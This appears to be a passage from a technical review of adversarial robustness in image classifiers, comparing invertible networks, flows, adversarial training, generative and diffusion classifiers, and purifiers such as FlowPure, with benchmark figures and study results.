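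Pope and colleagues reduced this drop in performance on unaltered images with hybrid adversarial training, which mixes equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images in every batch. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid model needed 0.2 more bits per dimension on unaltered images than the ordinary model, compared with 1.3 more for the model trained on attacked images alone. The hybrid model resisted the attack about as well as the model trained on attacked images alone. They note that this mixture is known to fail for classifiers.

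The method has not solved the detection problem. An attack with a bound of 8 still moves the hybrid model from 3.6 to 5.9 bits per dimension. The tables also cover only attacks that lower the likelihood of normal images, whereas an attacker who wants to pass a likelihood test needs to raise the likelihood. Pope and colleagues measured only likelihoods, so their results don't show whether a classifier built on a hybrid-trained flow would have higher robust accuracy.

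### A neural differential equation that seemed robust

Some invertible designs are meant to resist small perturbations without a detector. If neighbouring paths in a neural differential equation stay close together, a small change to the image should only slightly change where its path ends. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduces SONet, a network designed on this principle.

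Each block of SONet keeps two sets of numbers, x and z, and each set determines how the other changes. The weights that carry x into z are the negative transpose of those that carry z into x. Without the nonlinear functions, this makes the pair rotate around the origin, so its length never changes. Huang and colleagues prove that the full block is stable, meaning that inputs which start close enough stay close, however long the equation runs. The theorem gives no certified radius because it doesn't specify how close the inputs must start.

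SONet was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. SOBlock is a small ResNet in which only the first layer is a stabilised equation. For comparison, the same ResNet was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under attacks with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031. The last attack, SPSA, estimates the slope of the loss without using the network's gradients, by comparing the logits of randomly chosen nearby images.

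| Attack | SONet | SOBlock | ResNet with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36% | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62% | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25% | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 11.20% | 0% | 39.77% |
| SPSA | 15.10% | 11.68% | 65.97% |

Under 20 steps of PGD, the stabilised networks appear far more robust than the adversarially trained TRADES network, and they are also more accurate on unaltered images. But the Carlini-Wagner attack reduces SOBlock's accuracy to zero and SONet's to 11%. SPSA, which has less information than PGD, is weaker than PGD against the TRADES network, as expected. It is much stronger than PGD against the stabilised networks, so PGD must have missed adversarial examples and overstated their robustness.

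Huang and colleagues traced the problem to the program that solves the equation. An adaptive solver estimates its error at every step and adjusts the length of the next step accordingly. The step lengths depend on the image, so they change as the attacker alters it, and this distorts the gradients that PGD follows. In a larger version of SOBlock, three adaptive solvers gave accuracies of 58% to 71% under 20 steps of PGD. With two fixed-step solvers, the accuracy was 0%, although both networks classified more than 92% of unaltered images correctly.

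Letting the adaptive solver make larger errors also made the network look more robust. When Huang and colleagues raised one solver's tolerance from 0.001 to 0.1, the network's accuracy under PGD rose from 63.87% to 71.20%. Ordinary neural differential equations, which lack the stabilising weights, also looked more robust with an adaptive solver, with an accuracy of 42.69% compared with 0% for fixed steps. These results cast doubt on earlier reports that such networks are naturally more robust than conventional ones.

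SONet is not fully invertible, because it averages over positions before its final block. The result still matters for invertible classifiers because the solver hid the gradients, and an invertible neural differential equation also needs a solver. Bai and colleagues found no hidden gradients in their invertible residual network, which has no solver and which PGD defeated easily.

AutoAttack, a fixed set of three gradient-based attacks and one gradient-free attack, would probably have exposed SONet's weakness at once. It counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The studies by Fetaya and colleagues and Pope and colleagues predate its release in 2020, and the main papers by Bai and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Mackowiak and colleagues report no results with it. The standard version attacks only the classifier, so anyone testing a likelihood detector would have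 to adapt it first.

### Invertible networks as tools for attackers

An attacker can also exploit invertibility. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack change the image and run the whole network at every step. Bai and colleagues instead changed the output of their invertible classifier and ran the network backwards. They took the two most probable classes, made the second slightly more probable than the first, and searched for nuisance variables that kept the code entering the readout almost unchanged. This search involves only the last few layers. Running the rest of the network backwards then turns the new code into an image.

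The attack took 0.08 seconds per image, compared with 0.32 for PGD and 45 for Carlini-Wagner. A variant that adjusted the logits and nuisance variables together took 0.05 seconds and cut accuracy to 18.66%, but its perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 3.2, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 bound.

Other researchers use invertible networks to attack ordinary classifiers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks*, feed their network, AdvINN, the image under attack and an image that represents the target class. AdvINN splits both into coarse and fine detail and passes them through two affine coupling blocks, which exchange information between the images. It outputs the adversarial image and a leftover image that contains what the adversarial image has lost. Because the network loses no information overall, the leftover image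 shows which features of the original class the attack removed.

AdvINN, with its changes to each image bounded at 8/255, fooled the target classifiers on all the ImageNet images and 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 images. Its best version changed CIFAR-10 images by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.17, compared with 1.61 for PGD. An earlier system, AdvFlow, uses a normalizing flow to model what adversarial examples look like, which helps an attacker who can only submit images and see the results.

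*RevINN*, published in 2026, alters a photograph so that unauthorised networks misread it, but authorised users can reverse the alteration to recover the picture. Earlier methods made an adversarial image and then hid the information needed to undo the change inside it, which lowered the picture's quality and weakened the attack. *RevINN* makes the image both adversarial and reversible in one step by scrambling its fine detail with invertible layers. In tests on four vision transformers, its success rate ranged from 82.9% to 99.0%.

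## Do robust classifiers keep more information or less?

Invertible networks keep all the information in an image by design, which some researchers hope will make classifiers robust. Others have made ordinary networks robust through adversarial training, then examined how much information about the image remained in the features. These networks keep more information than normally trained ones by some measures and less by others.

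### Reconstructing images from robust features

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained against small ℓ2 perturbations. They studied the features just before the logits, where the network describes an image of 150,528 numbers with only 2,048. They took a source photograph and a target photograph, and searched for the change δ to the source that made its features R match the target's:

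minimise ‖R(source + δ) − R(target)‖₂

With the ordinary network, the altered photograph often still looked like the source although its features were nearly identical to the target's, whereas with the robust network it came to resemble the target. The robust network gave the same result when the search started from random noise, and when the target belonged to a class absent from the training data. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of δ, they could match the target's features in the ordinary network without moving far from the source, but in the robust network they could not match them closely until the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training.

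A two-number image shows how this can happen. Suppose x₁ is something people can see and x₂ is a faint pattern they can't, and an ordinary network computes the feature x₁ + 100·x₂. The source (1, 0) has the feature 1 and the target (−1, 0) has the feature −1. Lowering the source's x₂ by 0.02 makes the features match, but the picture looks the same. If a robust network's feature is x₁ alone, the features match only when x₁ changes from 1 to −1, and people can see that change.

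The search follows the network's gradients, so the robust network may do better only because its gradients lead to more natural pictures. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by training a separate generator to turn a classifier's 1,000 ImageNet logits directly into a 64 × 64 image. During training, a second network scored each image on whether it looked natural and matched the logits.

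The reconstructions preserved colours, textures, backgrounds and usually the object itself, even for photographs the classifier got wrong. They lost left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs with the originals, and judged the one from the robust network closer 76.5% of the time. The generator has learned what ImageNet photographs look like, so it may add plausible details that the logits don't contain. But it also takes random noise as input, and changing this noise altered the picture less when the logits came from the robust network. The robust logits therefore seem to determine more of the image.

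*Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) reports a similar result for VGG-16. Reconstructions from the network's robust features were 2.7 decibels better on average, which corresponds to nearly halving the squared pixel error.

Teterwak and colleagues ask whether the reverse is also true, and invertible features make a classifier more robust. Exact invertibility does not have this effect, since PGD easily fooled the invertible residual network of Bai and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that the features of invertible networks don't seem to be organised the way people see images. Gradually changing one image's features into another's produces plausible intermediate pictures with a robust network, but not with an i-RevNet.

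### How adversarial training reduces information

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. One of their measures is Fisher information, which describes how strongly a network's features respond to small changes in the image. They show that for a small perturbation of ℓ2 size ε,

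largest change in the features ≈ (ε²/2) · λ

KL divergence measures the change, and λ is the Fisher information in the direction where the features are most sensitive. Adversarial training limits the left-hand side, so it has to reduce λ.

The two-number example shows why this is compatible with better reconstructions. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature, the Fisher information is the sum of the squared slopes, which is 1² + 100² = 10,001 for the ordinary feature x₁ + 100·x₂ and 1 for the robust feature x₁. With ε = 0.02, the largest change is 2 nats for the ordinary feature and 0.0002 for the robust one. The ordinary feature has 10,000 times as much Fisher information, but nearly all of it concerns the invisible pattern. It predicts x₁ less well because a change of 0.02 in x₂ affects it as much as reversing x₁.

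Mutual information is infinite for any exactly invertible network without noise, so it can't show whether robust classifiers keep more information or less. Terzi and colleagues instead use effective information, which measures only the information that remains after random noise is added to the network's weights. The noise imitates the randomness of training and is largest for the weights that matter least to the classification. Effective information falls when Fisher information falls, according to their approximate formula. An image can therefore be recoverable from a network's exact features even though the classifier uses little of it.

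Terzi and colleagues also reconstructed images from the noisy networks to show what the classifier relies on. A robust CIFAR-10 network, for example, used the colour green as a sign of a frog. Robust features can therefore still be poor evidence of the true class.

Terzi and colleagues tested more directly whether a simple readout can use the features for a new task. They kept the features of a ResNet-50 fixed and retrained only its final linear layer and the normalisation before it.

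| First trained on | New task | Robust features | Ordinary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | 88.1% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 58.3% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet | House numbers (SVHN) | 76.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | Bird species | 35.9% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | Dog breeds | 66.3% | 88.4% |

Robust features were much better for tasks unlike the original one, such as reading digits, but much worse for telling dog breeds apart, which ImageNet networks already learn to do. Adversarial training makes some information easier to read out and other information harder. Invertibility guarantees that the information is present, but not that a linear readout can use it, as Tschannen and colleagues found.

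### Privacy and robustness

If robust networks make visible detail easier to read out, they may also reveal more about the people in their training photographs. In a model inversion attack, an attacker with full access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct the face of someone it was trained to recognise. The attacker searches a face generator's outputs for a picture that the network confidently assigns to that person. Researchers measure leakage as the share of these pictures that a separate network identifies as the right person.

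Several defences try to prevent such attacks by reducing how much the network depends on information in its training images. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found that this dependence explains little about whether the attacks succeed. They trained one network on faces with randomly shuffled names until it had memorised 99.6% of the names, but the attack could not reconstruct the faces. They trained another on photographs with more than 97% of the pixels deleted. Its leakage was 59%, compared with 63% for a similarly accurate network trained on complete photographs.

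Robustness to very small perturbations was a much better predictor of leakage, with an R² of about 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect fit) across undefended networks and three types of defence. To test whether robustness was the cause, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. They perturbed a picture of one person until the network classified it as someone else, then trained the network to give that wrong answer. This rewards the network for using faint patterns instead of visible features. In an experiment that randomly assigned ten networks to ordinary or reversed training, reversed training reduced leakage from 84% to 6.5%.

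Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, showed that much of the privacy other defences seemed to provide without making the network less robust was an artefact of testing them with weak attacks. One defence's leakage rose from 10.5% to 69.2% when they changed the attack's loss function and made its initial learning rate ten times larger. The measured leakage also depended on the network used to recognise the reconstructed faces. An ordinary network recognised 43.0% of the faces reconstructed from an adversarially trained network, while a robust one recognised 90.1% of them.

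With better attacks and a robust judge, robustness became a better predictor of leakage for defences and training methods outside the original analysis, and the pseudo-R² rose from 0.60 to 0.74. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can protect training images without reducing robustness. These studies concern what a network reveals about its training set, not what its features retain of a new image. In both cases, though, information can be present but hard to extract, as with the memorised names.

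### Invariance within a norm bound

Robust features respond to visible changes, but a robust classifier's final answer may not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every image. No perturbation can change its answer, but the classifier is useless. A more realistic example is an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most pixels are already close to one or the other, so small ℓ∞ perturbations rarely have an effect. But a "1" and a "4" that look quite different to a person can become identical after rounding.

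In their study of invariance and sensitivity, Tramèr and colleagues examine how often invariance-based adversarial examples occur within the bounds that defences use. The original definition of these examples set no limit on the size of the change, so an attacker could use any misclassified image. Tramèr and colleagues also require that the altered image lie within a distance ε of the original, and that people recognise it as another class instead of finding it unrecognisable.

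Such examples exist because norms don't match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image of another class. The ℓ2 norm isn't aligned because replacing an object can be as small a change in ℓ2 as adding harmless noise, as with the goldfinch and the pineapple.

When the distance is misaligned, no choice of ε is right. Suppose the smallest change that alters an image's true class has size 3, while some harmless change has size 5. A classifier robust only to changes smaller than 3 may still be fooled by the harmless change, but one robust to every change up to size 5 must ignore the change that alters the true class. The smallest class-altering change also varies in size from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into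 each other than others, so a bound that is safe for one digit may be too large for another.

Finding a better distance is as hard as solving the classification problem. With a perfectly aligned distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, because the nearest example would always have the right label. A perfect classifier would also provide an aligned distance, equal to 0 between images of the same class and 1 between images of different classes.

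### Changing digits without changing the answer

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only image dataset on which classifiers were robust to large perturbations. Their automated attack works without access to any classifier. For each of 100 test digits, it searches the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and resizing. The ℓ∞ version then moves every pixel towards this digit by at most ε. The ℓ0 version copies only the groups of pixels that matter most, and its successful examples changed about 26 pixels on average. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same bounds.

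Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Bound | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | none fixed | 55% |
| ℓ∞, automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| ℓ∞, by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| ℓ∞, automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| ℓ∞, by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

A bound of 0.4 therefore allows changes that alter the true class of most digits. A classifier that keeps its original answer on these images is wrong, but is scored as right under the usual measure of robust accuracy. The next table compares this measure with agreement, the share of successfully altered digits to which the classifier gives the new human label. Binary-ABS is a generative classifier that rounds pixels to black or white.

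| Classifier | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Trained with PGD at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The agreement figures come from small sets of images. In the 2019 study by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended network's labels also matched people's on none of the successful ℓ∞ examples, so the gap at 0.3 may depend on which network is used for comparison. The trend across a series of similar networks is stronger evidence. Agreement with people's labels fell as Tramèr and colleagues raised the adversarial training bound from 0 to 0.4, and even networks trained with a bound below 0.1 had lower agreement than undefended ones.

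The harm also extended to larger perturbations than the protection did. A network trained to resist perturbations of size 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, but it was more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance-based examples of that size.

Certified classifiers have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues built a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only about 60% (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The certificate's proof is correct, but the classifier should have changed its answer on these images.

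It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. The usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 is less than a tenth of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that CIFAR-10 perturbations of 25/255 can mislead people and that perturbations of 32/255 can turn one class into another. Some defences have aimed for robustness at 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues expect the trade-off to appear on photographs once classifiers can withstand larger perturbations.

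### Features that are too robust

Such a classifier can still score well on ordinary test images, partly because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the dataset contains few of the borderline shapes on which the classifier would fail. The classifier must also use some feature that predicts the label and is hard to change. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust when they predict the label in the dataset but not in the wider task.

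A simplified version of their model has two features. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true class. The second is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in the real world, but in the cleaned-up dataset it has the same sign as the first 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature is 99% accurate on the dataset, and no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1 can change its answer. Its measured robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 is therefore 99%. But an attacker can reverse the first feature's sign, and so the true class, with a change of just over 0.5, without changing the classifier's answer.

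The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 may be such a feature in MNIST. It is a fairly good sign of an "8" there and remains predictive under perturbations of 0.4, but it is probably not very informative about handwritten digits in general.

The proposed remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images with their labels unchanged. In the example, setting the second feature at random would force the classifier to use the first. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits before adding adversarial perturbations. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

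Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) instead added human-labelled invariance-based examples to the training set (*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*). They tested small MNIST networks on 100 digits perturbed within an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 and on 100 invariance-based examples made by hand.

| Training | Accuracy on perturbed digits | Accuracy on invariance-based examples |
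|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of example gave the best compromise, but the resulting network was less accurate on each kind than the best network specialised for it. The labels also affected accuracy. When Rauter and colleagues gave an ordinary network 500 invariance-based examples labelled by the attack algorithm instead of by people, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

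### What follows for invertible classifiers

Jacobsen and colleagues call invertible networks a promising way to control invariance, because these networks can't become invariant to anything before their final layer. However, the MNIST experiments test only the final answer. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish between a network's features and its final answer to explain why their results don't contradict those of Engstrom and colleagues. A robust network's features may change clearly when a "3" becomes a "5", even though its answer remains "3".

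Robustness to small perturbations and sensitivity to real changes are therefore separate goals, and invertibility alone achieves neither. An invertible network can contain any classifier without changing that classifier's predictions, so an invertible version of the undefended MNIST network still has a robust accuracy of 0%, and one of the certified network still agrees with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits.

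Invertibility guarantees that the edited digit and the original have different codes, so a better readout could tell them apart. But a readout that correctly changed its answer from "3" to "5" after an edit of size 0.4 would no longer count as robust for that digit at ε = 0.4.

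## How do invertible classifiers compare with the defences used today?

An invertible network keeps every feature of an image, but its designer still has to choose which features the classifier should rely on. One way to do this is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call adversarial training the most common and effective empirical defence.

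### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over training images of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ within the bound that maximises the current network's loss on image x with true class y. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

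Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so PGD approximates it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Each weight update then takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

For a linear classifier, the maximum has a simple formula. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 and the classifier is right when y·(w·x) is positive. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers this quantity by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the worst-case score is negative if the classifier uses them all and positive if it ignores the weak ones. Adversarial training therefore removes the weak features from the decision, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues wanted a classifier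 to use all the information about the class, including what the weak features carry.

A popular variant called TRADES takes the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds β times the KL divergence between the network's class probabilities for the unaltered and attacked images. A larger β puts more weight on giving both images the same answer. Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Ordinary accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed close to 71%.

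Adversarial training is prone to overfitting, so robust accuracy on test images can fall while the training loss is still improving. The most effective remedy so far is to train on large numbers of images from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. In the comparison by Huang, Chen and Lin, a network trained without generated images had a robust accuracy of 55.27% on CIFAR-10. A smaller network of the same type reached 63.35% with a million generated images, and 67.31% with 20 million and longer training. The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the gain did not come from additional real photographs.

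### Current robust accuracies

Researchers now usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. Torp and colleagues list its four attacks:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, applied to the cross-entropy loss.
- A targeted Auto-PGD, which aims for particular wrong classes. Its loss is a ratio of gaps between logits, so multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't affect it.
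- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which alters random square patches and uses only the network's scores, not its gradients.

The attack settings are fixed, so a defender can't make a network look robust by choosing weak ones. But the attacks aren't adapted to each defence. RobustBench therefore excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation when they classify an image, because adaptive attacks often break such defences. Huang, Chen and Lin note that the competitive entries all rely on adversarial training.

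The most robust networks that Bunzel reported in July 2026 all date from 2024. On CIFAR-10, the top network had a robust accuracy of 75.28% at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. At an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, the top network had a robust accuracy of 87.28% and an ordinary accuracy of 95.51%. On ImageNet, the top network had a robust accuracy of 62.12% at an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 and an ordinary accuracy of 78.80%. All three networks were adversarially trained and then modified with MeanSparse, which makes their features sparser.

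Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a large vision transformer. The model does not hold the leaderboard's top place, but it was more accurate than the top entry on unaltered images, at 95.76%. Huang, Chen and Lin raised a smaller transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% by training its internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model. The same method raised one ImageNet network's robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42%.

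Making these networks robust lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel reports that the leaders are 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended classifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 12.2 points less accurate on ImageNet. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. The 30 ImageNet entries were on average 8.5 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

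Invertible classifiers are far less robust than the best defences used today. Under PGD at 8/255, the invertible residual network of Bai and colleagues was 7.71% accurate, about a tenth of the leader's figure, even though PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack. An adaptive attack fooled the flow-based classifiers of Fetaya and colleagues every time, using perturbations about a quarter as large as the ℓ2 bound at which the leader still classifies 87.28% of images correctly.

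However, neither group adversarially trained its invertible classifiers. The min-max formula doesn't depend on the architecture, so it could apply to an invertible network too. The comparison shows that invertibility is no substitute for adversarial training, but not how well the two would work together.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, since AutoAttack may miss some adversarial examples. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that certified accuracy is never higher than accuracy under AutoAttack for the same network and bound. A defender who needs a proof can use a 1-Lipschitz network instead, but the certified radii are small.

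### Generative classifiers without flows

A flow is only one way to model the images of each class. In 2019, Schott and colleagues used variational autoencoders, one for each MNIST digit. To classify an image, their system searches each of the ten autoencoders for a code that is probable and reproduces the image well. The result of each search approximates a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood under that class, and the system picks the class with the highest value.

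Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, credit ABS with showing that generative classifiers could resist attacks on MNIST better than ordinary ones. But Tramèr and colleagues later turned digits into different digits while changing each pixel by at most 0.3 (an ℓ∞ bound), and Binary-ABS, a version of ABS, did not recognise the new digits.

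Diffusion classifiers apply the same idea to photographs. They also rely on a lower bound, because a diffusion model's exact likelihood is too hard to compute. The classifier adds random noise to the image and runs the model once for each class, with the class as an additional input, to predict what noise was added. It then picks the class with the smallest

average of ‖predicted noise − actual noise‖²

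The correct class should help the model predict the noise. A single noise sample gives an unreliable estimate, so the method averages over dozens or hundreds. Classifying one image with 25 samples for each of 100 classes takes 2,500 runs of a large network.

Chen, Inouye and Gao measured how much computation a diffusion classifier needs on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The classifier used 25 samples per class in its first stage, then 250 for the five most promising classes. It was 90.30% accurate and needed 415,056 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) per image, while ResNet-50 was 91.90% accurate and needed 4.1 GFLOPs. The diffusion classifier took about 100,000 times as much computation for slightly lower accuracy, and the computation in its first stage grows in proportion to the number of classes.

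The computation that diffusion classifiers require also makes them hard to attack thoroughly. Huang, Chen and Lin cite a 2024 study that found them robust to adversarial attacks, but say that the computation required limits full evaluation on datasets such as ImageNet. They also tested whether a diffusion model's features are robust on their own. A linear readout of these features withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary classifier did, but was not competitive with adversarial training. They kept the noise fixed in this test so that randomness could not make the readout look more robust than it was.

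Chen, Inouye and Gao reduced the cost with a visual autoregressive model, or VAR. An encoder turns the image into 680 tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, arranged in grids r₁, r₂, … from coarse to fine. The model predicts each grid from the coarser ones and the class, so the likelihood is a product:

p(image | class) = p(r₁ | class) × p(r₂ | r₁, class) × p(r₃ | r₁, r₂, class) × …

The model computes the whole product in one run per class, without sampling. The coarse grids are often enough to rule out most classes, and the first five hold only 55 of the 680 tokens. The final system, A-VARC+, uses the first six grids to choose ten candidates and all the grids to reduce these to three. It then picks one of the three by averaging over slightly altered copies of the image's features. It was 89.32% accurate and used 4,649 GFLOPs, which is about 1% of the diffusion classifier's compute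 but over 1,000 times that of ResNet-50.

The averaging compensates for the tokens' sensitivity to noise, which could matter under attack. When Chen, Inouye and Gao added a little noise to the encoder's features, the decoded picture looked almost the same, but 69% of the tokens changed and the likelihood shifted noticeably. They did not test A-VARC+ against norm-bounded attacks, but on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, it scored 10.0%, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50 and 21.7% for a vision transformer. Nobody had optimised those photographs against A-VARC+, so the score is weak evidence of its robust accuracy.

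Better image models did not make better classifiers here either. The largest VAR generated much more realistic pictures than the smallest, but it classified only 64.96% of images correctly, compared with 83.30% for the smallest. Chen, Inouye and Gao think a stronger model can predict the finer grids from the coarser ones even when the class is wrong, so the class has less influence on the likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues had found a similar conflict in flows.

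A flow with one Gaussian per class is much faster than these models because it runs only once per image. The ImageNet flow of Mackowiak and colleagues, at β = 1, needed 9.2 GFLOPs in the same comparison. Its accuracy was 51.12%, surprisingly low given that Mackowiak and colleagues reported 67.30% for the harder task of choosing among all 1,000 classes. The two evaluations may have prepared the images differently.

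### Cleaning the image first

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation before classification. DiffPure, a well-known purifier, adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The added noise is supposed to drown out the attacker's changes, so the denoised image shows only the original content. Too much noise also destroys real detail, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

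*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the diffusion model with a continuous normalizing flow, which moves an image along a path set by a learned velocity. The deterministic version, one of two purifiers in the paper, trains on pairs of images, an attacked image x₀ and its clean original x₁. The network receives the blend (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁ at a random time t between 0 and 1 and learns to output the velocity x₁ − x₀.

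To purify an image, FlowPure starts at t = 0 and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the current velocity. If an attacker has raised a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53, the ideal velocity is −0.03. Each step then lowers the pixel by 0.003, and ten steps restore it to 0.50.

The second purifier needs no attacked images for training. It multiplies the image by 0.85, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and then follows a flow towards clean images, adding more noise at every step. The table shows its average accuracy because its output can change from run to run. All results are for CIFAR-10, and the attacks have an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255.

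| Defence | No attack | PGD, attacker unaware of purifier | BPDA, attacker aware | DiffHammer, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.81% | 0.04% | – | – |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.00% | 92.23% | 13.34% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure, with noise | 89.60% | 88.81% | 73.95% | 43.12% |
| DiffPure | 89.99% | 89.10% | 71.74% | 40.64% |

The deterministic version works almost perfectly against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the purifier, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, DiffHammer, an adaptive attack designed for purifiers, reduced its accuracy to 1.17%. Even an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier can defeat it by using a different norm, as Auto-PGD with an ℓ2 bound did when it reduced accuracy to 16.40%.

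The noisy version holds up better, but testing it with BPDA greatly overstates its robustness. BPDA uses approximate gradients through the purifier, while DiffHammer computes exact gradients through a shortened version of it and concentrates on the random paths where purification is most likely to fail. An attacker can also resubmit the same image until the noise leads to a mistake. If the attack counts as successful when at least one of ten tries causes a mistake, the noisy version's accuracy under DiffHammer falls to 21.87%. Even without an attack, the noisy version misclassifies about a quarter of images at least once in ten tries.

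Collaert and colleagues conclude that none of the purifiers they tested is practical against a fully informed attacker, and that adversarial training remains more effective in that case. They argue that real attackers often know less. FlowPure can also flag an attack when the initial velocity is unusually large. This method detected PGD attacks almost perfectly, but only in tests where the attacker did not know about the defence.

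### Does invertibility help FlowPure?

Like other neural differential equations, the continuous normalizing flow in FlowPure is invertible if its equation is solved exactly. Running it backwards would turn a purified image back into the attacked one, but FlowPure never does this. Its ten steps may not be invertible, since each works like a residual block and nothing in the training keeps its Lipschitz constant below 1. The classifier that follows is an ordinary, lossy network.

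A purifier should turn every attacked version of a photograph into the same clean picture, which exact invertibility would prevent. An invertible function must give different inputs different outputs, so it can bring those versions closer together but can't make them identical. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.7, while the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the undefended network of Bai and colleagues with perturbations whose ℓ2 length averaged 0.085. To protect a similarly fragile classifier, an invertible purifier would have to shrink perturbations about 20-fold in every direction an attacker might choose.

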